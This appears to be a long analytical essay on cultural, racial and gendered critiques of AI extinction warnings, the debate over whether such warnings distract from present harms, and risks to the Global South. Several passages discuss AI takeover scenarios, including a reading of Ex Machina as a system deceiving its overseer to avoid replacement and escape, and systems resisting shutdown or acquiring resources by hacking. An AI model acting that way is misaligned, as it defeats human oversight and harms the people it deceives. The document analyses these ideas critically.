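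Ming is an awkward example for the second explanation. He is an emperor who threatens to conquer the earth, so white audiences could evidently imagine a powerful enemy of another race. Cave and Dihal also don't compare AI characters with Hollywood characters in general. If white actors play nearly as large a share of detectives and doctors as of robots, the whiteness of robots needs little separate explanation.

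Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, replied that whiteness takes many forms on screen and combines with gender and other traits. Cave and Dihal (2021), in *Race and AI*, answered that images can vary without being diverse. They argue that white characters may play any part, while a character of color has to represent a whole group and is given that group's stereotypes. This answer makes their theory easier to test, since researchers could count the roles that white characters and characters of color play. Without such a count, any white character, whether servant, lover or killer, could seem to confirm the theory.

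Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objects that AI is essentially the automation of mathematics and logic, not white oppression. That may be true of the technology, but Cave and Dihal write about how people portray it.

### Servants, rivals and the fear of losing power

Syed Mustafa Ali, a computing scholar at the Open University, applies this kind of reading to the warnings themselves. *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (Ali, 2024) extends his earlier work, which connects AI's "purported" existential risk to "White Crisis", a situation in which challenges to white dominance make white people anxious. In his account, the world they fear will end is the racial hierarchy that Europeans began to build in 1492. As colonized people win recognition as human, white elites aspire to become "transhuman", which keeps the old distance between the two groups. Ali suggests that talk of existential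 risk helps preserve white power, though perhaps only as rhetoric, and he presents White Crisis as one influence among several.

Ali's evidence consists mostly of historical parallels, going back to medieval Christians who saw Muslims as the armies of the Antichrist. Parallels cannot show that racial anxiety leads anyone to fear AI. A survey could test this by asking whether people who feel threatened by demographic change worry more about an AI takeover. YouGov's polling gives no sign of such a link, since Black and Hispanic Americans were the most likely to be very concerned. Ali is writing about the community that issues the warnings, so polls of the public count only against a broader version of his claim. But even within that community, campaigners who want AI stopped don't fit his argument well, because stopping it would also delay any transhuman future.

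In *Surrogate Humanity*, a 2015 article that preceded a book of the same name, Atanasoski and Vora argue that machines take over degraded work that societies had assigned by race and gender, and that technology often just hides the people who still do it. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, for instance, customers order small tasks through a website and never meet the workers. In *Disenchanting Technoliberalism*, a review of the book, Schnepf (2021) explains that, in their theory, the free individual of liberal thought has always depended on somebody unfree, and robots now take that place. In one chapter of the book, Atanasoski and Vora argue that fear of killer robots makes this individual seem the model of a human being. On this reading, people fear a machine revolt partly because a master who lost his servant would also lose his independence.

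The article also discusses the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon, who held that the colonized "thing" becomes a man by freeing himself. Fanon describes revolt from the rebels' side, while *R.U.R.* shows it largely from the owners' side. A reader whose ancestors were slaves may therefore sympathize with Radius. This doesn't settle whether an actual AI system would deserve that sympathy, and a system could be dangerous either way.

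In an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kerry McInerney, a gender studies scholar at Cambridge, argues that talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China revives the "Yellow Peril", the old Western image of Asians as a threat to civilization. That image also likened Asians to machines. Colonial employers regarded indentured Asian laborers as insensitive and suited to routine work, and Americans still picture China as a "human factory". McInerney condemns the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs and says she isn't defending its AI policy. She objects to treating the rivalry as a clash of civilizations, which leaves little to negotiate because it faults the other side for its identity rather than its actions.

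This imagery can push policy away from caution about AI. In an essay opposing safety regulation, Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, an executive at the defense contractor Palantir told analysts that "we are at war with China". In *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, Povolny (2025) thinks that profit really drives the race and that such talk has become a reason to abandon safeguards.

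Great powers also compete when they have no racial differences, and the same executives might have said similar things about a Russian model. Comparing American statements about Chinese AI with Cold War statements about Soviet rockets would help show how much the Yellow Peril adds to ordinary rivalry.

### Obedient assistants and dangerous androids

*A Great Worker*, in the Dublin Review of Books, observes that Čapek's robots cannot reproduce, but buyers still want robot maids, shop assistants and typists to look female. Apple and Amazon later gave their voice assistants women's voices in the United States. In 2019 UNESCO titled a report on the subject *I'd Blush If I Could*, after Siri's reply to a sexual insult. One exception to the pattern was Siri in Britain, which first had a man's voice.

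The dangerous female android is nearly as old as the robot maid. In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), an inventor makes a robot in the likeness of Maria, a gentle woman whom the city's workers trust. The robot dances for rich men, then incites the workers to wreck the machines that keep their homes from flooding, and a crowd burns it at the stake. The critic Andreas Huyssen argued that the film merges fear of technology with men's fear of female sexuality. The assistant and the android both start as machines in a woman's shape that exist to serve, and such a machine becomes frightening when it has its own aims or serves somebody else.

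Feminist critics find gender even in the superintelligence imagined by philosophers and engineers, which usually has no body. Western thinkers long associated men with reason and women with the body. Alison Adam argued in *Artificial Knowing* (1998) that AI researchers had modeled knowledge on a supposedly universal, bodiless knower who was implicitly male. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) traces the idea of intelligence as an "unembodied mathematical construct" back at least to Descartes, who separated mind from matter. On this reading, superintelligence perfects a masculine ideal of an intellect that depends on nobody and masters everything, but it also terrifies the men who hold that ideal because they would no longer be in control.

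This reading identifies a real gap in some takeover stories, which assume that intelligence alone brings mastery. Even a brilliant machine would need chips, electricity and repairs, along with money or people to do things for it. Defenders can fill the gap by explaining how a system might get these things, for instance by breaking into other computers or hiring people online. Whether or not that explanation is convincing, it doesn't depend on associating reason with men.

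### Ava and Kyoko

Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) combines most of these images. Nathan, who runs a search-engine company, invites a young programmer named Caleb to his isolated house to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious. She has a white woman's face and a partly transparent body, and lives behind glass. Caleb falls for her and learns that Nathan intends to replace her with a newer model, which would end her as a person. He helps her escape. Nathan's real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to get out. She kills Nathan, leaves Caleb locked in the house and goes off to live among people.

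Cave and Dihal cite Ava, the robot at the center of *Ex Machina*, as a "hyper-feminine" white woman whom white audiences can accept as their superior. Another robot, Kyoko, looks East Asian and never speaks. She cooks for Nathan, serves him and sleeps with him. Caleb finds recordings of earlier robots held prisoner, including another who looks East Asian and destroys her own arms trying to get out. Before leaving, Ava covers her mechanical body with skin from discarded models. The film therefore includes robots who are not white, but the white one has most of the robots' dialogue, plans the escape and is the only one who gets out.

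This division of roles fits Cave and Dihal's theory that whiteness is associated with intelligence and power. It also fits McInerney's point, which she takes from the scholar Anne Anlin Cheng, that Western culture has treated Asian women as ornamental and nearly artificial. But Kyoko is more than an ornament, because she is the first to stab Nathan. Garland may also be criticizing the arrangement, since the film presents Nathan, who designed these women and chose their bodies, as a drunken bully. A critic can identify the stereotypes, but would have to ask viewers whether the film strengthens their prejudices or makes them uncomfortable.

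An AI safety researcher could describe the same plot without mentioning race or gender. A developer gives a system the goal of leaving a building, plans to replace the system, and makes security depend on a person it can deceive. The system pursues its goal and shows no concern for that person. Caleb trusts Ava because of her face, but a different system could use money, flattery or a stolen password. Ava's sex appeal matters to the story, but Nathan's security would still have this weakness if she communicated only by text.

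### What the images can change

Critics draw conclusions of very different strength from such readings, and each needs its own test.

| Possible conclusion | Example | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The imagery affects which dangers seem vivid | A killer android is easier to picture than a biased medical algorithm | Giving different groups the same article with different pictures, then comparing their worries |
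| The imagery affects whom people trust to respond | Magazines show white scientists as rescuers | Varying the experts' race and gender, then asking who should advise the government |
| The danger itself is a projection | Fear of AI takeover is really fear of a slave revolt | Removing the imagery from the argument and checking whether the premises still have support |

The conclusion about vividness is plausible, and many defenders of the existential-risk framing would welcome it. They complain that images of red-eyed robots lead people to expect machines that hate humans and to overlook software that does harm while pursuing an assigned goal. Cave and Dihal suggest that machines portrayed as white may also focus attention on white professionals' jobs instead of on groups that AI is likely to hurt more. Vivid films could also make people take the risk less seriously, since someone who has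 seen *The Terminator* may dismiss every warning as science fiction. The experiments Cave and Dihal cite measured reactions to individual robots, so they don't show how films change people's ranking of dangers.

There is less evidence about trust, but some examples illustrate the idea. In 2017 the British edition of *Wired* ran an article called "Earth's Guardians" about people working on existential threats, with a photograph of four men and two women, all white Europeans. *Gender, Power, and AI*, the Clayman Institute's report on a panel discussion at Stanford, quotes the scholar Safiya Noble as saying that "great men of science mythologies" dominate the technology industry. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) compares warnings about AI to religious prophecies in which a corrupted world passes through tribulation and mortal danger until a savior brings paradise. AI researchers take the savior's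 part. Audiences who absorb this plot may overlook a union or a regulator that could also reduce the danger.

### Is the danger a projection?

Thelot also draws the strongest conclusion. He thinks AI warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties", because they share this structure with older prophecies. This debunking argument works only if the technical case for loss of control depends on the imagery. Otherwise, the resemblance may explain why people find the case gripping without weakening it.

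The resemblance is weak evidence because the pattern fits many other claims. People who warn about climate change also describe a damaged world, coming disasters, a threat to survival, a rescue by scientists or governments, and a greener society afterwards. Thelot's version also combines the optimists' promise of paradise with the pessimists' threat of extinction. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay critical of techno-futurism, argues that Toby Ord's claims about AI resemble evangelical prophecy more than climate science. It still concludes that AI poses a very real risk, which people can discuss without the religious story.

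Defenders deny that they need the imagery, and the usual argument contains no revolt in Čapek's sense. Radius resents his masters and wants to rule, while the misaligned system in Truthdig's account of the argument kills people because they "are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Grba, a severe critic of the field, reports that one prominent version rests on poor control over systems with simplistic reasoning, not on an "intrinsic will to power". The merit of an argument about goals and faulty training does not depend on the history of slavery or on films about seductive androids. Defenders can also cite Anthropic's security incidents of 2026 as evidence about real systems.

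Critics would do better to argue that the language of the warnings hides weak steps than to call the whole argument a myth. Words such as "takeover", "escape" and "control" come from human conflicts, and they may make a doubtful step seem obvious. Grba accuses Bostrom and others of assuming that, because humans and other animals evolved to dominate, any intelligent being will try to. If a forecaster's estimate rests on that assumption, the imagery of mastery may well be inflating the estimate. The standard argument relies instead on the claim that staying switched on would help a machine achieve its goals. A reader can test a warning by rewriting it without masters, rebels or monsters and checking which steps are still supported by reasons.

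Stories from outside the West could show how far the fear of machine revolt depends on Western ideas of race. In the *Popol Vuh*, a sacred book of the K'iche' Maya, pots and grindstones turn on the wooden people who mistreated them. Medieval Japanese tales describe discarded household tools that come to life and take revenge on their owners. Neither the Maya story nor the Japanese tales were modelled on Atlantic slavery. In the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), a robot turns violent and builds an army of copies, but in Nnedi Okorafor's "Mother of Invention", set in Nigeria, an intelligent house protects its pregnant owner. To learn which plots are typical, researchers would need large samples of Japanese, African and Indian stories, including some by writers who had little contact with Hollywood.

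The stories might also affect real AI systems. Developers train language models on text that can include *R.U.R.* and the many later stories it influenced. If a model learns from them how an AI behaves when its makers threaten to shut it down, the stories could contribute to the danger they depict. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without such stories and comparing their behavior.

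## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Many critics hold that talk of extinction, even if it is well founded, draws attention away from people whom AI already hurts. More precisely, the displacement claim is that present harms get less public concern, research, funding or legal attention than they would if nobody had made extinction the chief reason to govern AI.

Nobody can observe how the press would have covered AI without the extinction warnings, and figures that seem to show whether the warnings displaced coverage of present harms are often inconclusive. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a month about AI, eight of them about present harms. After the warnings begin, it runs forty, twelve of them about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 80% to 30%, but the number has risen. Whether the warnings displaced any of these stories depends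 on how many the paper would have printed without them. If the arrival of ChatGPT alone would have led it to print twenty, the warnings displaced eight.

### Where the claim comes from

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the biases and other harms of large language models. Gebru and three of her co-authors objected. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, and asks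 regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, calls ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and four colleagues developed this charge in "AI and the Falling Sky" (2024). *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, by Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, summarizes that article and argues that catastrophizing "sells too well". In their view, a biased algorithm or a breach of privacy looks trifling next to annihilation, and investors pay philosophers to study future threats instead of present ones. An experiment can test whether thinking about annihilation makes people see present harms as trifling.

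Critics often cite two remarks from 2023 as proof that people who warn of extinction dismiss everything else, but both sound different in context. One is Max Tegmark's remark about other issues ceasing to matter after extinction. It appears in Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, the transcript of a broadcast from the week of the extinction statement. Earlier in the broadcast, Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory AI, said that women had warned of existing harms for years while mostly white men in the industry ignored them. The interviewer then asked Tegmark whether talk of extinction was a distraction. Before making the remark that critics quote, he strongly supported what Petty had said and compared choosing between the two kinds of risk to giving up cancer prevention because it distracts from stroke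 prevention.

Geoffrey Hinton said that replacement by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) quotes him as adding that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Both men rank extinction higher, but neither recommends neglecting discrimination. The ranking can still cause neglect. For example, a foundation officer who agrees with Hinton and has money for one grant probably won't give it to an auditor of hiring software.

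Petty also pointed out that companies had got rid of their own ethics staff. The best-known cases fit the displacement claim poorly. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper (Google maintains that she resigned), and Twitter's ethics team disappeared after Elon Musk took over in 2022. Both events came before the wave of extinction warnings in 2023, and Gebru's criticism of a technology that Google was developing is an obvious explanation for her departure.

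### What the warnings do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short opening passages about existential risk. Others read five about immediate risks, five about AI's benefits, or nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups.

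Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later studies, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk. The P-values, which the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested, indicate how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large.

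| What participants rated | First study to ask | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (P below 0.005) | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (P below 0.005) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

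The headlines made AI seem more capable of existential harm, but they did not consistently make immediate harms seem less serious. In February they raised people's ratings of AI's capability of causing immediate harms. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance and was not reproduced in the larger June study. The June study's unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a rough 95% interval from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.40. Averaging the two studies gives a fall of somewhat under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, which could be due to chance. Jecker's contrast between annihilation and trifles may have some effect on how people judge the size of immediate harms, but these experiments suggest that the effect is small at most.

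The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the result and says that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. The February ratings fit this view, but the June ratings are too uncertain to confirm it. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes makes the more cautious claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

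Her caution is sensible, because reading five short items once and answering immediately is different from following the news for years. The experiment also didn't make stories about existential risk compete with other stories for space. A newspaper's front page has limited room, so the loss that critics fear may occur when a story about extinction displaces one about, for example, a wrongful arrest.

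Messages about extinction do badly when they compete with other messages about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person answered fifteen questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from a set of eighteen. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk had the lowest average score of the six themes. The abstract overstates this result by saying it held "across all demographics", since existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

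This test compared how persuasive the messages were and did not measure whether hearing one weakens another. Still, a message that persuades so few people is unlikely to draw much attention from those that persuade many. Inequality, the tested theme closest to the critics' concerns, was also among the themes respondents more often picked as least persuasive, so the public may be slow to act on injustice for reasons unrelated to talk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups and want governments to reduce catastrophic risk, also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

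EPIC (2024), an American digital-rights organization, accused the industry of trying to shift discussion to hypothetical future risks, but concluded that the attempt had failed and that the focus was "now squarely on the present". Polls support that judgment, since far more Americans say they are very concerned about deepfakes than about extinction.

### Research

Researchers in the two fields seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify the papers and their authors, then mapped who had written with whom. Of the collaborations, 83.1% were between people in the same field. The map contains few short routes between the fields, and the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of them. When Roytburg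 and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others.

Roytburg and Miller name the "Distraction Argument" as one source of the split but decline to judge it. Their data could not settle it, because fields that rarely write papers together, such as cardiology and dermatology, are not necessarily drawing attention or resources from each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found an even wider separation in what papers discuss. They collected 3,555 papers and had a language model score how far each engaged with the other field. About 95% did not engage with it substantially. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other side, while 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems. Ethics papers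 were more prone to confrontation than safety papers. People who ignore each other's work can still compete for the same jobs and students, but neither study measured that competition.

Counts of papers over time come closer to testing whether safety research displaces ethics research. Silva and Oduro found that ethics kept a share of 5% to 7% while safety grew, which is evidence against displacement. At machine-learning and language conferences alone, however, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. A critic can also answer that ethics would have grown if safety had not. Testing that would require following researchers' careers. Safety drew many researchers away from ethics if many of its new researchers had published on fairness before 2023 or would have chosen it as students, but not if they came mostly from general machine learning.

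### Money

Displacement is easiest to imagine with funding, but whether it happens depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Many donors to AI safety are effective altruists, who might well fund mosquito nets rather than audits of facial recognition if they lost interest in AI. In that case, the extinction framing diverts money from malaria prevention, not from AI ethics. Musk's foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. He would probably not have given that money to AI ethics instead, since his takeover of Twitter ended the work of its ethics team.

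Other foundations have continued to pay for work on AI's effects on society. In October 2025 ten of them, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, an initiative that covers subjects such as democracy, education and labor. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, the main funder associated with effective altruism, had offered $40 million for technical research on AI safety. Two announcements covering different periods can't show which field receives more in total, but they make it hard to believe that fear of extinction dominates philanthropy as a whole. A foundation that cut its grants for civil-rights work on AI when it took up existential risk would be clear evidence of displacement.

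Talk of extinction is more likely to draw attention from present harms in government, where one department often pays for work on both. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. But the announcement concerned weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse more than extinction, and several of these are present harms. In the United States, *Wired* reported a month later that the government's standards agency had removed "AI safety" along with "AI fairness" from the skills it sought in partner researchers.

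### Law and the people who make it

In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 papers on existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) hold that the idea already shapes policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for advanced models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. These examples show that the warnings reached politicians, but neither identifies a measure against discrimination that failed because of them. Bareis and colleagues also name Marc Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk to the center of American policymaking, which is odd, since he has opposed the regulations meant to reduce it.

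*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords thought fears about AI's threat to human existence were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

If extinction had crowded other subjects out of legislation, recent laws should deal mainly with the most capable models. The record is more mixed.

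| Jurisdiction | The most capable models | Deepfakes and chatbots | Automated decisions and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 | A ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, began to apply on December 2, 2026 | An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 |
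| United States (federal) | In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order that made developers report safety tests | The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent | The order that Trump revoked had also told agencies to guard against discrimination by AI |
| California | SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk | A law signed in October 2025 sets safety rules for companion chatbots | Civil-rights rules for automated hiring took effect in October 2025, but the governor vetoed a broader bill on workplace decisions |
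| Colorado | | | In August 2025 legislators postponed a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination |

Measures against deepfakes did well in these places, while measures on automated decisions were delayed or vetoed. A critic could take the last column as evidence of displacement, especially in Europe and California, where rules for the most capable models went ahead. But the European amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, which cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing, also introduced the nudification ban. The Commission said it proposed the delay because technical standards were not ready.

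Opposition from businesses and conservatives is another likely cause, and neither kind depends on fear of extinction. SB 53 binds a handful of developers, while a law on automated hiring or lending affects thousands of employers and banks. Many conservatives in the United States also object to the aim of such laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws and singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism.

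The warnings might still have taken time or support from the other measures behind the scenes, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot rule this out. They measured the concern of ordinary people, who can worry about several risks at once, whereas officials and funders have to divide up hearings, staff and grants. If a committee has ten days for hearings and spends three on extinction, it has seven left for everything else, even if its members care about bias as much as before. Officials also learn about AI over years from advisers, lobbyists and colleagues, so testing their reaction to five headlines would reveal little. A better test would compare legislatures that took up extinction at different times and check whether their work on discrimination then slowed.

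### The opposite worry

People who expect severe danger soon worry that a focus on present harms could draw attention from future ones. If regulators spend the next two years on chatbots and hiring software, they may have nothing ready when AI systems become able to overpower their makers.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children, but they also describe how a focus on present harms could draw attention from catastrophic risks. They hope anger about everyday harms will lead to independent audits, tests before release and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophes. They warn that such campaigns may instead stall at symbolic measures, such as parental controls for chatbots, that calm the public without giving governments any new capacity. The European ban on nudification apps might look like an example. To show that it was one, defenders of the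 existential-risk framing would need evidence that the same officials would otherwise have worked on loss of control. They ask their critics for the same kind of evidence.

Yoshua Bengio, who appeared on the same Democracy Now! broadcast as Petty and Tegmark, doubts that the two aims compete so directly. He said that regulation adopted in the short term would help with all the risks. He also thought that if disinformation destabilized democracies, they would be less able to deal with an existential threat.

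Defenders of existential-risk framings think it is worse to delay work on extinction risk than work on present harms, because a permanent loss of control allows no second attempt. But delaying a law on facial recognition also harms people, and although a later law could protect others, it could not undo the wrongful arrests already made. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match by facial-recognition software, and held her for 11 hours.

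## Whether the poor would suffer most in an AI catastrophe

Critics who call extinction risk a distraction usually speak up for people with little money or power, above all in the Global South. But an AI catastrophe would harm those people too. Several African researchers expect it to hit the poor hardest, and conclude that the poor have more reason to worry about advanced AI.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

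Researchers who study disasters distinguish an earthquake from the damage it does, since a strong one in an empty desert may hurt nobody. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply this distinction to existential risk, which they write as

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an outside source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness within human systems, such as buildings that collapse easily or a government that nobody trusts in an emergency. Exposure is the extent to which a hazard can reach those weaknesses, so a city of weak buildings is at risk only if it stands in an earthquake zone.

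Liu and colleagues think existential-risk research pays too much attention to hazards and too little to "boring apocalypses", in which modest shocks bring down fragile societies. They focus on humanity as a whole rather than on differences between countries. They accept that some hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes our part of the universe uninhabitable, are so enormous that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter.

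### The same failure in two countries

In a hypothetical example, a rich country and a poor one each have 50 million people, and banks in both use the same AI system to run their payment networks. Each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in the system stops electronic payments for two weeks.

| Invented figures | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: chance of the failure each year | 1% | 1% |
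| Exposure: share of people who rely on electronic payments | 90% | 40% |
| Vulnerability: chance that one of them goes without food or medicine | 1% | 10% |
| People harmed if the failure happens | 450,000 | 2 million |
| Expected number harmed per year | 4,500 | 20,000 |

The poor country does worse even though fewer of its people use electronic payments, because its households store little food and its shops can't give credit for long. If 80% of its people used electronic payments instead of 40%, the expected number harmed would double to 40,000. If only 5% did, the number would be 2,500, fewer than in the rich country. People who can't afford a technology can be protected from its failure, but they lose that protection as the technology spreads to them.

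Data on health care in sub-Saharan Africa also suggest that the poor would suffer most. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage. Only 40% of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity. The region's exposure to AI is also growing. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

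Ireri and colleagues also criticize how AI companies define a severe catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but 150% of Kenya's. Britain could cover most of it from reserves and borrow the rest, while Kenya has only $10 billion in reserves. One event would seldom destroy the same dollar amount in both countries, since Kenya has less to destroy, so the comparison doesn't show that Kenya would lose more. But an accident that cost Kenya a full year's output, about $130 billion, would still fall below the dollar threshold. Ireri and colleagues instead propose a threshold of 5% of a country's output, which is about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $180 billion for Britain.

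### Are present harms already as large?

Singh and Vale use Liu and his co-authors' idea of unequal vulnerability and exposure to make a much stronger claim: that the military, economic and environmental risks AI now poses to Southern populations are "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the feared takeover. Liu and his co-authors, by contrast, call research on superintelligence worthwhile and necessary. Singh and Vale's evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, and each of their three examples has changed since.

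The first is partly autonomous weapons, which they say Northern states mostly use against Southern populations. They cite a UN report that a force in Libya had used weapons with "fire, forget and find" capabilities against retreating fighters. Such weapons have spread, and the pattern is no longer so one-sided. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) mentions Russian drones in Ukraine as well as Israel's AI targeting system. It also reports accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates supplied drones to the warring sides in Sudan. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) worry that autonomous drones used in African counter-terrorism could accidentally harm civilians, and that armed groups could hijack military AI. These reports make the danger credible, but they don't establish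 how many deaths were caused by AI rather than by a human operator's decision.

The second example is outsourced office work. Singh and Vale cite a forecast that bots would handle 35% of some call-center work by the end of 2021, and they fear for workers in the Philippines. AI systems have become far more capable since then. Segun and colleagues report that Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to its outsourcing association, and that a chatbot at the African telecom company MTN has affected the number of call-center staff. They don't say how many people have lost their jobs. *AI Safety in Africa* (University of Cape Town, 2025) repeats Segun's wider concern that automation may close off outsourcing as a path to development. That would also hurt people who have never worked in a call center.

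The figures for electronic waste are better, but they cover all electronics. The world threw away a record 62 million tonnes in 2022, up 82% from 2010, and a dump in Accra, Ghana, receives an estimated 15,000 tons. Segun and colleagues reasonably expect demand for AI chips to add to this waste, but AI's share is unknown, and much of what ends up in such dumps is ordinary household equipment.

All three harms are real or likely, but nothing in the essay comes near the 80 million expected deaths implied by a 1% chance of extinction, so the harms are not of "equivalent magnitude" at that probability. If the chance were one in a million, the figure would be 8,000, and present harms might well exceed it. Singh and Vale's comparison therefore depends on a probability that they never estimate. They could make a better argument that a country that has lost its outsourcing income and poisoned its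 soil will cope worse with later catastrophes, and that present harms deserve attention partly for that reason.

### Why Southern countries might fear advanced AI more

Abungu and colleagues start from the same inequalities but reach a different conclusion. They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that match or outdo people at economically valuable work, and in late 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They describe six dangers.

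| Danger | Why it might hit Southern countries harder |
|---|---|
| Economic decline | Their main advantage is cheap labor, which automation makes less valuable |
| Worse wars | They already have many armed conflicts, and foreign powers supply the weapons |
| Lasting dictatorship | Courts, regulators and civil society are often too weak to stop AI surveillance |
| Manipulation | Many people trust AI highly, and average levels of education are lower |
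| Cultural subordination | Developers train systems mostly on Western data and judgments |
| Mass death from misalignment | People there would die from a technology that mainly benefits others |

The evidence behind these rows varies in strength. The economic argument is among the strongest, because it doesn't require AI to malfunction. If a company in Ohio can replace a Kenyan contractor with software at home, Kenya loses the income and the software's owner keeps the savings. In the argument about dictatorship, AI systems could do the work of soldiers and police who might otherwise refuse to fire on a crowd. The argument about manipulation is weaker. Abungu and colleagues infer it partly from studies of who believes misinformation, but people who can't read may also use chatbots less, so they could be less exposed to manipulation even if they are more vulnerable to it.

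The claim in the last row is of a different kind from the others. Abungu and colleagues say that deaths from misaligned AI would be particularly unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor gained much from it. They don't argue that it would kill a larger share of Kenyans than of Canadians. They add that extinction would go against the care for future generations found in the traditions of many Southern communities.

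They also argue that national laws offer limited protection, because people can get around a ban on foreign AI services with a virtual private network, and the data centers that run the systems may be in other countries. As far as they knew in December 2024, no Southern regulator had yet investigated the use of AI in its society. They therefore want Southern governments to act while companies are still developing the systems, by appointing expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, writing its risks into national and regional policy, and forming coalitions to press the companies and Western states. They want researchers and civil society groups to add pressure too.

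However, Abungu and colleagues also say these countries have little bargaining power. They urge governments to find and use whatever leverage they have, but give few examples of what a coalition could withhold from an AI company.

### What African and Indian researchers put first

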